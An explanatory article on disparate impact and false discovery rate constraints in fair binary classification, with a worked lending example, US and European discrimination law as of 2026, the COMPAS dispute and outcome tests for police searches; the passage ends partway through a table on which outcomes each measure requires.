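# Disparate Impact and False Discovery Rate Constraints in Fair Classification

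## What do disparate impact and false discovery rate measure?

Disparate impact and the false discovery rate are statistics for checking whether an automated decision system treats groups of people alike. Disparate impact compares how often the system selects members of each group, such as women and men applying for a loan. The false discovery rate (FDR) measures how often the system is wrong about the people it selects. A designer can turn either statistic into a constraint, a condition the system must meet even if doing so reduces accuracy or profit.

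The systems in question are binary classifiers, which sort people into a positive and a negative class by predicting, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan, a defendant will commit another crime, or a patient has a heart condition. In most classifiers, a statistical model first gives each person a score, which in the simplest case estimates the probability that the person's true outcome is positive. Everyone whose score is above a threshold then receives a positive prediction. The literature calls these people "selected", even when the prediction is bad for them.

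The true outcome becomes known later, if at all. Comparing it with the prediction places each person in one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. With loans, the true positives (TP) are borrowers who repay and the false positives (FP) are borrowers who default. The false negatives (FN) are refused applicants who would have repaid, and the true negatives (TN) are refused applicants who would have defaulted. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. A classifier's designer has no direct control over this rate, as Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

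### A worked example

Suppose that a lender scores two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and that only four scores occur.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 400 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, which means that each score matches the share of people with that score who repay. For example, seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group. Multiplying each score by the number of people who have it and adding the results gives 580 people in group A who would repay and 390 in group B, so the base rates are 58% and 39%.

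The lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, show when this threshold is best for a lender with no fairness constraint. Let α be what the lender gains by approving someone who repays, compared with refusing that person, and let β be the same quantity for someone who defaults, normally a negative number. The lender does best by approving everyone whose probability of repaying exceeds −β/(α − β), with the same threshold for every group. The threshold is 0.5 if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, and 0.8 if it costs four times as much.

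In group A the lender approves 600 people, of whom 480 repay and 120 default, and refuses 400, of whom 100 would have repaid. In group B it approves 300, of whom 230 repay and 70 default, and refuses 700, of whom 160 would have repaid. The standard measures can be calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
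| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 120/600 = 20% | 70/300 = 23.3% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 480/600 = 80% | 230/300 = 76.7% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 100/400 = 25% | 160/700 = 22.9% |
| Within-group error rate | (FP + FN) / everyone in the group | 220/1,000 = 22% | 230/1,000 = 23% |

Precision, also called positive predictive value, is one minus the FDR. The within-group error rate counts mistakes about both the people selected and the people not selected. It equals the selection rate times the FDR, plus the share of people not selected times the false omission rate. For group A, that is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 25% = 22%. Two groups can therefore have the same FDR but quite different error rates.

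With these scores, 22% and 23% are also the lowest error rates that any rule can reach. Approving a person with score *p* is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and refusing them is a mistake with probability *p*, so a threshold of 0.5 always gives the decision less likely to be wrong. A rule that reaches the lowest possible error rate is called a Bayes-optimal classifier. This one is also group-blind, because it doesn't use group membership when it turns scores into decisions. A group-aware rule may use group membership, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group.

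The FDRs differ because the mix of people above the threshold differs between the groups, even though the scores are equally accurate for both and the threshold is the same. Half of those approved in group A have a score of 0.9, against a third in group B, so the average approved applicant in group B is a slightly worse risk. Chouldechova notes more generally that calibrated scores can give unequal precision at a given threshold because the distribution of scores differs between groups. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* proves inequalities of this kind, for selection rates and precision among other measures, in calibrated models where base rates differ and one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as scores rise. The example fits this pattern, with half as many people in group A as in group B at a score of 0.1 and three times as many at 0.9.

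Selection rate and FDR also respond differently when decisions change. Suppose the lender approves another 100 people in each group, all with a score of 0.4, and 60 of each 100 will default. Both selection rates rise by ten points. The FDR rises from 20% to 25.7% in group A and from 23.3% to 32.5% in group B. The increase is larger in group B because the lender had already approved fewer borrowers there. The denominator of the selection rate is the size of the group, which is fixed, whereas the denominator of the FDR is the number of people selected, which depends on the classifier. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, therefore class the selection rate as a linear function of the classifier's decisions and the FDR as a linear-fractional one. A limit on the FDR is thus a linear-fractional constraint, which is harder to build into a learning algorithm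 than a linear one.

### False discoveries and false positives

The FDR is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both have false positives in the numerator, but the false positive rate divides them by the number of people whose true outcome is negative: FP / (FP + TN). In group A, the lender approves 120 of the 420 applicants who would default if approved, so the false positive rate is 28.6%. In group B, it approves 70 of the 610 such applicants, so the rate is 11.5%.

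The two rates put the groups in opposite order. Group B has the higher FDR, while group A has a false positive rate two and a half times as high. Chouldechova gives the identity that connects them, in which *b* is the base rate and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the classifier misses:

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

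For group A, this gives 1.38 × 0.25 × 0.83, or 28.6% again. For group B, it gives 0.64 × 0.30 × 0.59, or 11.5%. Most of the gap comes from the first and last factors, so comparing false positive rates reflects differences in base rates and missed positives that comparing FDRs does not. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants, was largely about which of these rates should be equal.

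A lender can calculate its FDR from its own loan records, since it sees which borrowers default. To calculate its false positive rate, it would also need to know how many refused applicants would have defaulted, which it never observes. In detention decisions, the FDR itself is hard to measure, because we can rarely observe whether a person in custody would have reoffended if released.

The term "false discovery rate" (FDR) comes from multiple hypothesis testing, where it means the expected share of rejected null hypotheses (assumptions that an effect is absent) that were rejected falsely. Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021) show in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* that this matches the use in fair classification if each selected person counts as a rejected hypothesis. In the testing literature, however, the name refers only to the expected proportion, while fairness audits often use it for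 the proportion in a single data set.

### Ratios and differences

Real classifiers almost never give two groups exactly equal rates, so a constraint usually leaves some slack. There are two common ways to write it. If *r* stands for whichever rate is at issue, measured separately in each group, the constraint is either

- a ratio: lowest *r* / highest *r* ≥ τ, with τ between 0 and 1; or
- a difference: highest *r* − lowest *r* ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1.

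When *r* is the selection rate, the first expression is the disparate impact ratio, and setting τ to 0.8 gives the four-fifths threshold in US employment guidelines. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) calls this ratio "disparate impact", while Chouldechova uses the term for any penalty policy that has an unintended and disproportionate adverse effect on one group. When *r* is the FDR, the two expressions are the two forms of an FDR constraint.

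Both forms require exact equality when τ = 1 or ε = 0. Equality of selection rates is called demographic parity, or statistical parity. Equality of FDRs is called predictive parity, and it is equivalent to equal precision because precision is one minus the FDR.

That equivalence no longer holds once a ratio constraint allows any slack. Suppose a classifier has an FDR of 5% in one group and 10% in the other. The ratio of the FDRs is 0.5, which looks like a serious disparity, but the ratio of the corresponding precisions, 95% and 90%, is about 0.95, which looks like almost none. The difference between the groups is five percentage points on either measure.

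Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, describes the same effect with test results. At one pass mark, 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail, a ratio of 1.85. Lowering the pass mark reduces these rates to 5% and about 13%, which raises their ratio to 2.60. The ratio of the advantaged group's pass rate to the disadvantaged group's, however, falls from 1.27 to 1.09. The disparity therefore appears to grow when measured by failure rates and to shrink when measured by pass rates.

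*Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier et al., 2024) proves that one minus the ratio of two rates equals their difference divided by the larger rate. A five-point gap therefore gives a ratio of 0.5 when the larger rate is 10%, but about 0.95 when it is 95%. Requiring a ratio of at least τ also limits the difference to at most 1 − τ, whereas a small difference is compatible with almost any ratio when both rates are low. Ratio constraints on precision can also rule out very little. If every group has a precision of at least 80%, the precision ratio cannot fall below 0.8, so a constraint with τ = 0.8 would accept one group with no false discoveries and another in which a fifth of the people selected are false discoveries.

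In the lending example, the disparate impact ratio is 0.5 and the difference in selection rates is 30 points. The FDR ratio is 0.86 and the precision ratio is 0.96, although the difference is 3.3 points for both. With a threshold of τ = 0.9, the lender would fail on the FDR ratio but pass on the precision ratio.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the ratio or the difference. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to use the difference. They spoke to five teams that had used one of the two forms in training their models, and all five had chosen the difference because earlier papers did. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) also argues for ratios. Error rates of 51% and 50% are one point apart, and so are rates of 2% and 1%, but in the second case one group bears twice the risk of the other. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* reports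 that the researcher Žliobaitė advises against ratios because they are harder to interpret.

Than also concedes that a ratio of two tiny rates can reflect negligible fluctuations, and sets a minimum value for the denominator to deal with this. The problem matters for the FDR in particular because its denominator counts only the people selected. If a classifier selects 40 people from each group, FDRs of 5% and 10% amount to two mistakes and four, so a ratio of 0.5 is weak evidence of a real difference between the groups. The safest course is to report both forms along with the rates themselves.

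Some current tools and studies report only the difference between groups, while others also report the ratio. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software library for auditing models, covers both for selection rates. IBM's *False discovery rate difference evaluation metric* describes the difference in false discovery rates for binary classifiers and for prompts that have a generative model classify text. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports the difference in selection rates for all eight of its test domains and adds the disparate impact ratio where it is available.

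### Benefits and burdens

None of these formulas measures whether selection is good for the person selected. When selection means getting a loan, which is a benefit, a false discovery is a loan to someone who defaults. The lender is the first to lose, although the borrower may end up with a debt and a damaged credit record. The applicants with the clearest complaint are the false negatives, who would have repaid but were denied a loan.

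Detention, by contrast, is a burden, so a false discovery harms the person detained. If the scores in the example were probabilities of reoffending and the court detained everyone above 0.5, the false discoveries would be the 120 people in group A and 70 in group B who were detained although they would not have reoffended. Celis and colleagues mention a milder case from medicine, in which a wrong prediction of heart disease exposes a healthy patient to unnecessary treatment. Even within criminal justice, a positive prediction may be a benefit, because some risk scores, as Chouldechova notes, are used to direct help to people at high risk.

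Which outcome to label "positive" is a choice, and both measures depend on it. Rava and colleagues discuss mortgage decisions in which the institution may be selecting likely defaulters for rejection. If the lending example is recoded that way, every decision stays the same, but the people "selected" are now the 400 applicants in group A and 700 in group B whom the lender refuses. The ratio of selection rates changes from 0.5 to 0.57. The FDR becomes the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, which is 25% in group A and 22.9% in group B, so group A now has the higher FDR.

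## Where does the disparate impact criterion come from, and what does the law require?

The disparate impact ratio comes from US employment law, where it is a first step in deciding whether a hiring practice is justified. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse for one of these reasons. An employer can also be liable for disparate impact if a neutral practice excludes one group more than another and the employer cannot justify it, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

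### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test as a condition of employment. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The Court extended Title VII to practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" and held that employers could keep such practices only if business necessity justified them. It also said that Congress did not intend to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications.

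*Griggs* did not specify how large a disparity had to be before an employer had to explain it. In August 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, set a threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

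The rule has exceptions. A gap small enough to pass it can still count as disparate impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. If an employer hires six of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.5, which fails the rule, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, but the gap is about seven standard errors wide and very unlikely to be due to chance.

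The 0.8 threshold helps enforcement agencies decide which employers to look at, but it is not a general legal test. Congress never enacted it, and the EEOC (2026) acknowledges that Title VII lets it make binding rules only about procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Courts often rely on statistical significance tests instead, and the Guidelines do not apply to loans, housing or detention.

### The three stages of a case

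In 1989 the Supreme Court made these claims harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, required workers to identify the specific practice behind a disparity. It also left them with the burden of persuading the court that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing the doctrine, describes how a case now proceeds:

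1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that would meet its needs with less disparate impact.

Suppose the scores in the lending example predicted success in a job, and an employer hired everyone above 0.5. Selection rates of 60% and 30% would probably get a claimant past the first stage. At the second stage, the employer could answer that the scores are calibrated in both groups. The Guidelines call this general kind of evidence criterion-related validity, meaning data showing that a selection procedure predicts important elements of work behaviour. At the third stage, the claimant would need a better predictor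 or a different way of screening, because no other rule based on these scores makes so few mistakes. The employer could well win even though the ratio of selection rates is 0.5.

### What the machine-learning criterion leaves out

A constraint with τ = 0.8 reduces this procedure to its first stage. The designer checks the ratio but doesn't have to trace the gap to a particular practice or ask whether the score predicts anything worth predicting. The constraint also turns a rule of thumb that allows for sample size into a fixed limit. A classifier may therefore meet the constraint and still be unlawful, for instance because it uses race, or fail it and still be lawful because the employer can justify using it.

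Machine learning is more useful at the third stage, because developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but select groups at different rates. Any model with a higher ratio than the one in use is a candidate for the less discriminatory alternative. Searching for one this way costs far less than designing and validating a new written exam.

### Limits on the remedy

An employer cannot simply correct a low ratio by treating the groups differently. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", the practice of ranking candidates only against others of their own race. The provision prohibits a separate threshold for each race or sex, at least if a court regards the classifier's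 score as an employment test.

The employer in the example cannot reach a ratio of 0.8 with a single threshold unless it accepts all 2,000 applicants. If it lowered its threshold to 0.4, it would select 80% of group A and 60% of group B, for a ratio of 0.75. If it admitted only people with a score of 0.9, the ratio would fall to 0.33.

Discarding test results can also expose an employer to liability. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed the others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact before it takes race-based action to avoid that liability, and New Haven had none. The Court did allow employers to consider, before giving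 a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

That distinction matters because many fair-learning algorithms use group membership during training but produce a group-blind rule. Such training looks more like designing a test than rescoring one, which is the best argument that it is legal. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view and treats even race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. The Supreme Court has not decided the question for algorithms, so a group-blind rule is legally safer than a group-aware one but may still be unlawful.

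Employers once had somewhat more latitude for voluntary affirmative action. The Supreme Court approved limited plans in 1979 and 1987, and EEOC guidelines from 1979 protected employers that relied on them in good faith. The EEOC rescinded those guidelines on June 29, 2026, and employers can no longer use them as a defence (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026).

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other traits, with a narrow exception for special-purpose credit programmes. A lender could not ordinarily set a lower threshold for one race just to raise its disparate impact ratio.

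### The law in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Federal agencies have since withdrawn from enforcing the doctrine, but they cannot repeal the statutes behind it.

The Justice Department began by removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).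 Disparate impact is easiest to remove under Title VI because Congress never wrote it into that statute.

Disparate impact liability is harder to remove from employment law because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote it into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore proposed a narrower reading of Title VII in its opinion of June 9, 2026. Employers would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks would be presumed job related. Claimants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well, including on cost. The opinion also concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race.

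On this reading, disparate impact is merely a way to detect hidden intent. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court imposed liability despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. The opinion's response is that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious in that case because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. These facts cast doubt on the finding, but the Court did not base its decision on that doubt.

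The EEOC, whose chair had asked for the opinion, has also changed course. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how to check AI hiring tools for adverse impact, but the agency took the document off its website in January 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has stopped investigations based on disparate impact. On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records.

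The four-fifths rule may be rescinded next. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines on selection procedures, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The agency said this would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines, although the federal personnel office had already removed them from its hiring regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The National Law Review notes that rescission would also deprive employers of an accepted method of proving business necessity, while private plaintiffs could still sue them under Title VII. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't protect employers from these suits either, because it lacks the force of law.

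Two more regulators have moved against the doctrine in credit and housing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in November 2025 to remove it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. HUD cannot end disparate impact claims by regulation, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does, so claims about ordinary consumer loans are more vulnerable to the CFPB's change. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies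 to make decisions based on race.

Several states, by contrast, have applied their discrimination rules to automated employment decisions. California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that address automated hiring tools. New York City requires employers that use such tools to publish an annual bias audit, which reports each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, but the city sets no minimum ratio. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

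European law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. Under EU equality directives and the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither sets a numerical threshold like four-fifths. Under both, using a separate cutoff for each sex or race to correct the disadvantage would usually be direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions for positive action.

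### Arguments about equal selection rates

None of these laws requires demographic parity, so the case for it has to rest on other grounds. One is that the recorded outcomes may be biased. A hiring model learns from records such as supervisors' ratings, and if supervisors underrate one group, the model will too. The error also distorts measures calculated from the outcomes, including the FDR, but the selection rate is calculated without them. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the EEOC, raises a related worry about the data behind AI hiring tools. Burrows argues that the data do not sufficiently reflect all workers, so the tools can reject qualified people because of race, sex or disability.

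Another argument for equalising selection rates is that access can be valuable in itself. A first loan creates a credit history and a first job provides experience, so a group that lenders and employers have long turned away may have a low base rate partly for that reason. Selecting its members more often could raise that rate over time. This argument holds only if selection benefits people, which is doubtful for borrowers who go on to default, and it does not support equalising detention rates.

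Critics object that the criterion ignores real differences in outcomes. In the lending example, a perfect predictor would approve the 58% of group A and 39% of group B who would repay, but its disparate impact ratio would be 0.67, below four-fifths. The lender could reach a ratio of 1 by keeping its 600 approvals in group A and choosing 600 people from group B by lottery, of whom about 366 would default.

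The objection is weaker against the legal doctrine, at least as courts have traditionally understood it, because an employer can defend a disparity by showing that its test predicts performance. For Burrows, the central question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A constraint on selection rates alone allows no such defence, so its merits depend on whether the recorded outcomes are accurate and why they differ between groups, neither of which can be determined from the ratio of selection rates.

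## Why require equal false discovery rates?

A false discovery rate (FDR) constraint depends only on how often selections are wrong, which a disparate impact constraint does not take into account. One reason to require equal FDRs is that a positive prediction should be equally reliable in every group. If 80% of positive predictions are right for women but only 60% for men, a judge or doctor who gives them all the same weight will rely too heavily on the ones about men. A similar concern arises in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Chouldechova notes that the field has widely accepted standards for whether a test is free of predictive bias, which researchers have applied to criminal risk scores.

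Another reason applies when selection is a burden, such as detention or medical treatment. If one group has a higher FDR, a larger share of its selected members bear that burden unnecessarily.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared these scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or above as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its counts give the following rates.

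| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| False omission rate | 35.0% | 28.8% |

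ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe replied that error rates of this kind were the wrong test. As Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recount in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the company wanted positive and negative predictions to be equally reliable for both races, and said that COMPAS met this standard.

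ProPublica's own figures largely support Northpointe on positive predictions. The FDR is about four points higher for white defendants, a gap of roughly two standard errors, so chance could explain much of it. Northpointe's claim is weaker for negative predictions, since the low-risk label was wrong for 35% of the black defendants and 29% of the white defendants who received it.

Northpointe and ProPublica were answering different questions. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how often such labels are right, which depends on the FDR, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting the label anyway, which is the false positive rate. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the company had taken the view of its customers, mainly judges, and that defendants whom COMPAS had wrongly classified would see things very differently. Because rearrest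 rates were so far apart, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, an imperfect classifier cannot in general satisfy both sides.

The argument about burdens does not clearly favour Northpointe either. COMPAS wrongly labelled 22% of all black defendants higher risk, compared with 14% of all white defendants, even though the FDR was lower for black defendants. This happened because it gave the label to 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Equal FDRs therefore do not give members of each group the same chance of being wrongly selected.

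*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) argues that a fairness measure should compare people with equal moral claims, such as claims based on need or desert. The false positive rate compares defendants who did not reoffend, and they seem to have an equal claim to be left alone. The FDR compares defendants who share only the label the tool gave them, so it is a good measure of how far to trust that label but a weaker measure of who has been wronged.

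ProPublica's data have a flaw that affects the FDR, Northpointe's preferred measure, more than the false positive rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built the data set raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, but the FDR also depends heavily on the reoffending rate. If the other two rates stay the same, correcting the reoffending rate raises the FDR for all defendants from 39% to about 48%.

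### Searches and medical treatment

In policing, precision is known as the hit rate, the share of searches that find weapons, drugs or other contraband. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing such success rates across groups to test for discrimination, a method now called the outcome test. If officers find contraband less often when they search black drivers, they are probably searching them on weaker evidence. On this view, an unequal FDR is a sign of a double standard as well as a burden on the people searched.

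*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Officers found contraband on 32% of the white drivers they searched, 29% of the black drivers and 19% of the Hispanic drivers, so the FDRs were 68%, 71% and 81%. By Becker's reasoning, officers were searching black and especially Hispanic drivers too readily. The data include protective frisks for weapons, which require only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause.

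If false discovery rates differ, a positive prediction can justify medical treatment in one group but not in another. Suppose a drug does more good than harm only if the patient has at least a 70% chance of having the disease. If positive predictions are right 80% of the time in one group and 60% in another, doctors who treat everyone with a positive prediction will give the drug to many people in the second group who would be better off without it.

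Sometimes the problem is that the risk estimates are wrong. In a 2023 revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues consider diabetes screening, whose risks and inconvenience healthy people would rather avoid. A model that uses only age and body mass index overestimates the risk for white patients and underestimates it for Asian patients. A threshold of 1.5% estimated risk then works like a threshold of 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Some white patients undergo tests they would decline if they knew their true risk, while the model misses some Asian patients who should be tested. Comparing FDRs might reveal the problem, but the remedy is to correct the estimates.

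### Calibration and predictive parity

Groups can have different FDRs even when scores are calibrated and a single threshold applies to everyone, as in the lending example, where the FDRs are 20% and 23.3%. Calibration ensures that a particular score means the same thing in both groups, but predictive parity compares everyone selected from each group. When scores are calibrated, a group's precision is the average score of its selected members, and that average can differ between groups.

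Baumann and colleagues attribute some of the confusion in the literature to this difference between a score and a yes-or-no decision. If a tool reports only "high risk" or "low risk", each label is in effect a score, so the two ideas nearly coincide. For both labels to mean the same thing across groups, the groups must have equal precision and equal false omission rates.

The argument that a positive prediction should mean the same thing for every group is weaker when the decision-maker can see the full score, because calibration already provides that consistency. A loan officer who sees a calibrated score of 0.7 knows that the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, whatever their group. Equal FDRs add consistency only when the officer sees just "approve", and the lender could fix that by showing the score.

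Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history, much as in the illegal practice of redlining. Suppose the lender in the example ignored its information about group B and gave everyone in it the average score of 0.39. The scores would still be calibrated, but the lender would refuse all 1,000 people, including the 100 whose real chance of repaying is 90%. Comparing FDRs would not expose this, because group B would have no approved borrowers.

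### Infra-marginality

A threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, who barely qualify or barely miss. The FDR is an average over everyone selected, most of whom may be far from the margin, so it depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on the group's threshold. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Simoiu and colleagues give an invented case in which the outcome test is misleading. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. The hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband, is 75% for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, so the test finds discrimination against black drivers even though officers apply the same rule to both groups.

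The distortion can also hide discrimination. Police in Raleigh may have searched black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, although the hit rates suggest the opposite: police found contraband on 16% of the black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the search thresholds and the spread of risk together. The estimated threshold was a 6% chance of carrying contraband for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. The hit rate was higher for black drivers because more of them had a high chance of carrying contraband, possibly because it was more often in plain view. These estimates depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, so Raleigh is only a plausible example of the problem.

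Corbett-Davies and Goel generalize this point into an argument against predictive parity. If each kind of mistake is equally harmful no matter whom it affects, the best policy is a single threshold, as it is for the unconstrained lender. For example, if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain defendants with at least a 50% chance of committing one. This policy holds everyone to the same standard. But groups with different base rates necessarily have different distributions of risk, so the policy will usually produce different FDRs. Making them equal means departing from the common standard. The lender, for instance, could bring group B's FDR down to 20% by refusing half of that group's applicants with a score of 0.7, while still approving everyone in group A with that score.

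The argument counts against both sides of the COMPAS dispute, since false positive rates also depend on the distribution of risk. Its weak point is the assumption about costs. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detention may do more harm in some communities than in others, and that a lender might set different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. These are reasons for using different thresholds, but they don't suggest that the right thresholds would equalise FDRs.

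One possible reply is that infra-marginality is partly a symptom of poor prediction. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, for well-behaved data and a fixed threshold, more accurate classifiers have less of it, within a margin. A perfect classifier would have an FDR of zero in every group. A large FDR gap between groups may therefore be a reason to collect better information before adjusting the thresholds. But the group with the worse error rate does not necessarily have the worse predictions. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent reoffending in Broward County, black defendants had a much higher false positive rate, yet the model ranked them by risk about as well as it ranked white defendants.

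Hit rates are better evidence of discrimination when combined with selection rates. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) infer that searches discriminate against a group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. They prove that this inference is correct if one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as risk rises. The condition can fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group, but it held approximately in their data from lending, education and criminal justice.

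Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to black people. Loans are a benefit, so for them the test indicates discrimination against a group with a lower selection rate and a higher repayment rate. In the lending example, both rates are lower for Group B, so the test is inconclusive, as it should be when both groups face the same threshold. FDRs are therefore useful evidence of a double standard, but a gap between them does not prove one.

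### Which outcomes must be observed

The FDR also has a practical attraction, which is that it requires less information about outcomes than most other error measures.

| Measure | Whose outcomes it requires |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Nobody's |
| FDR and precision | People selected |
| False omission rate | People not selected |
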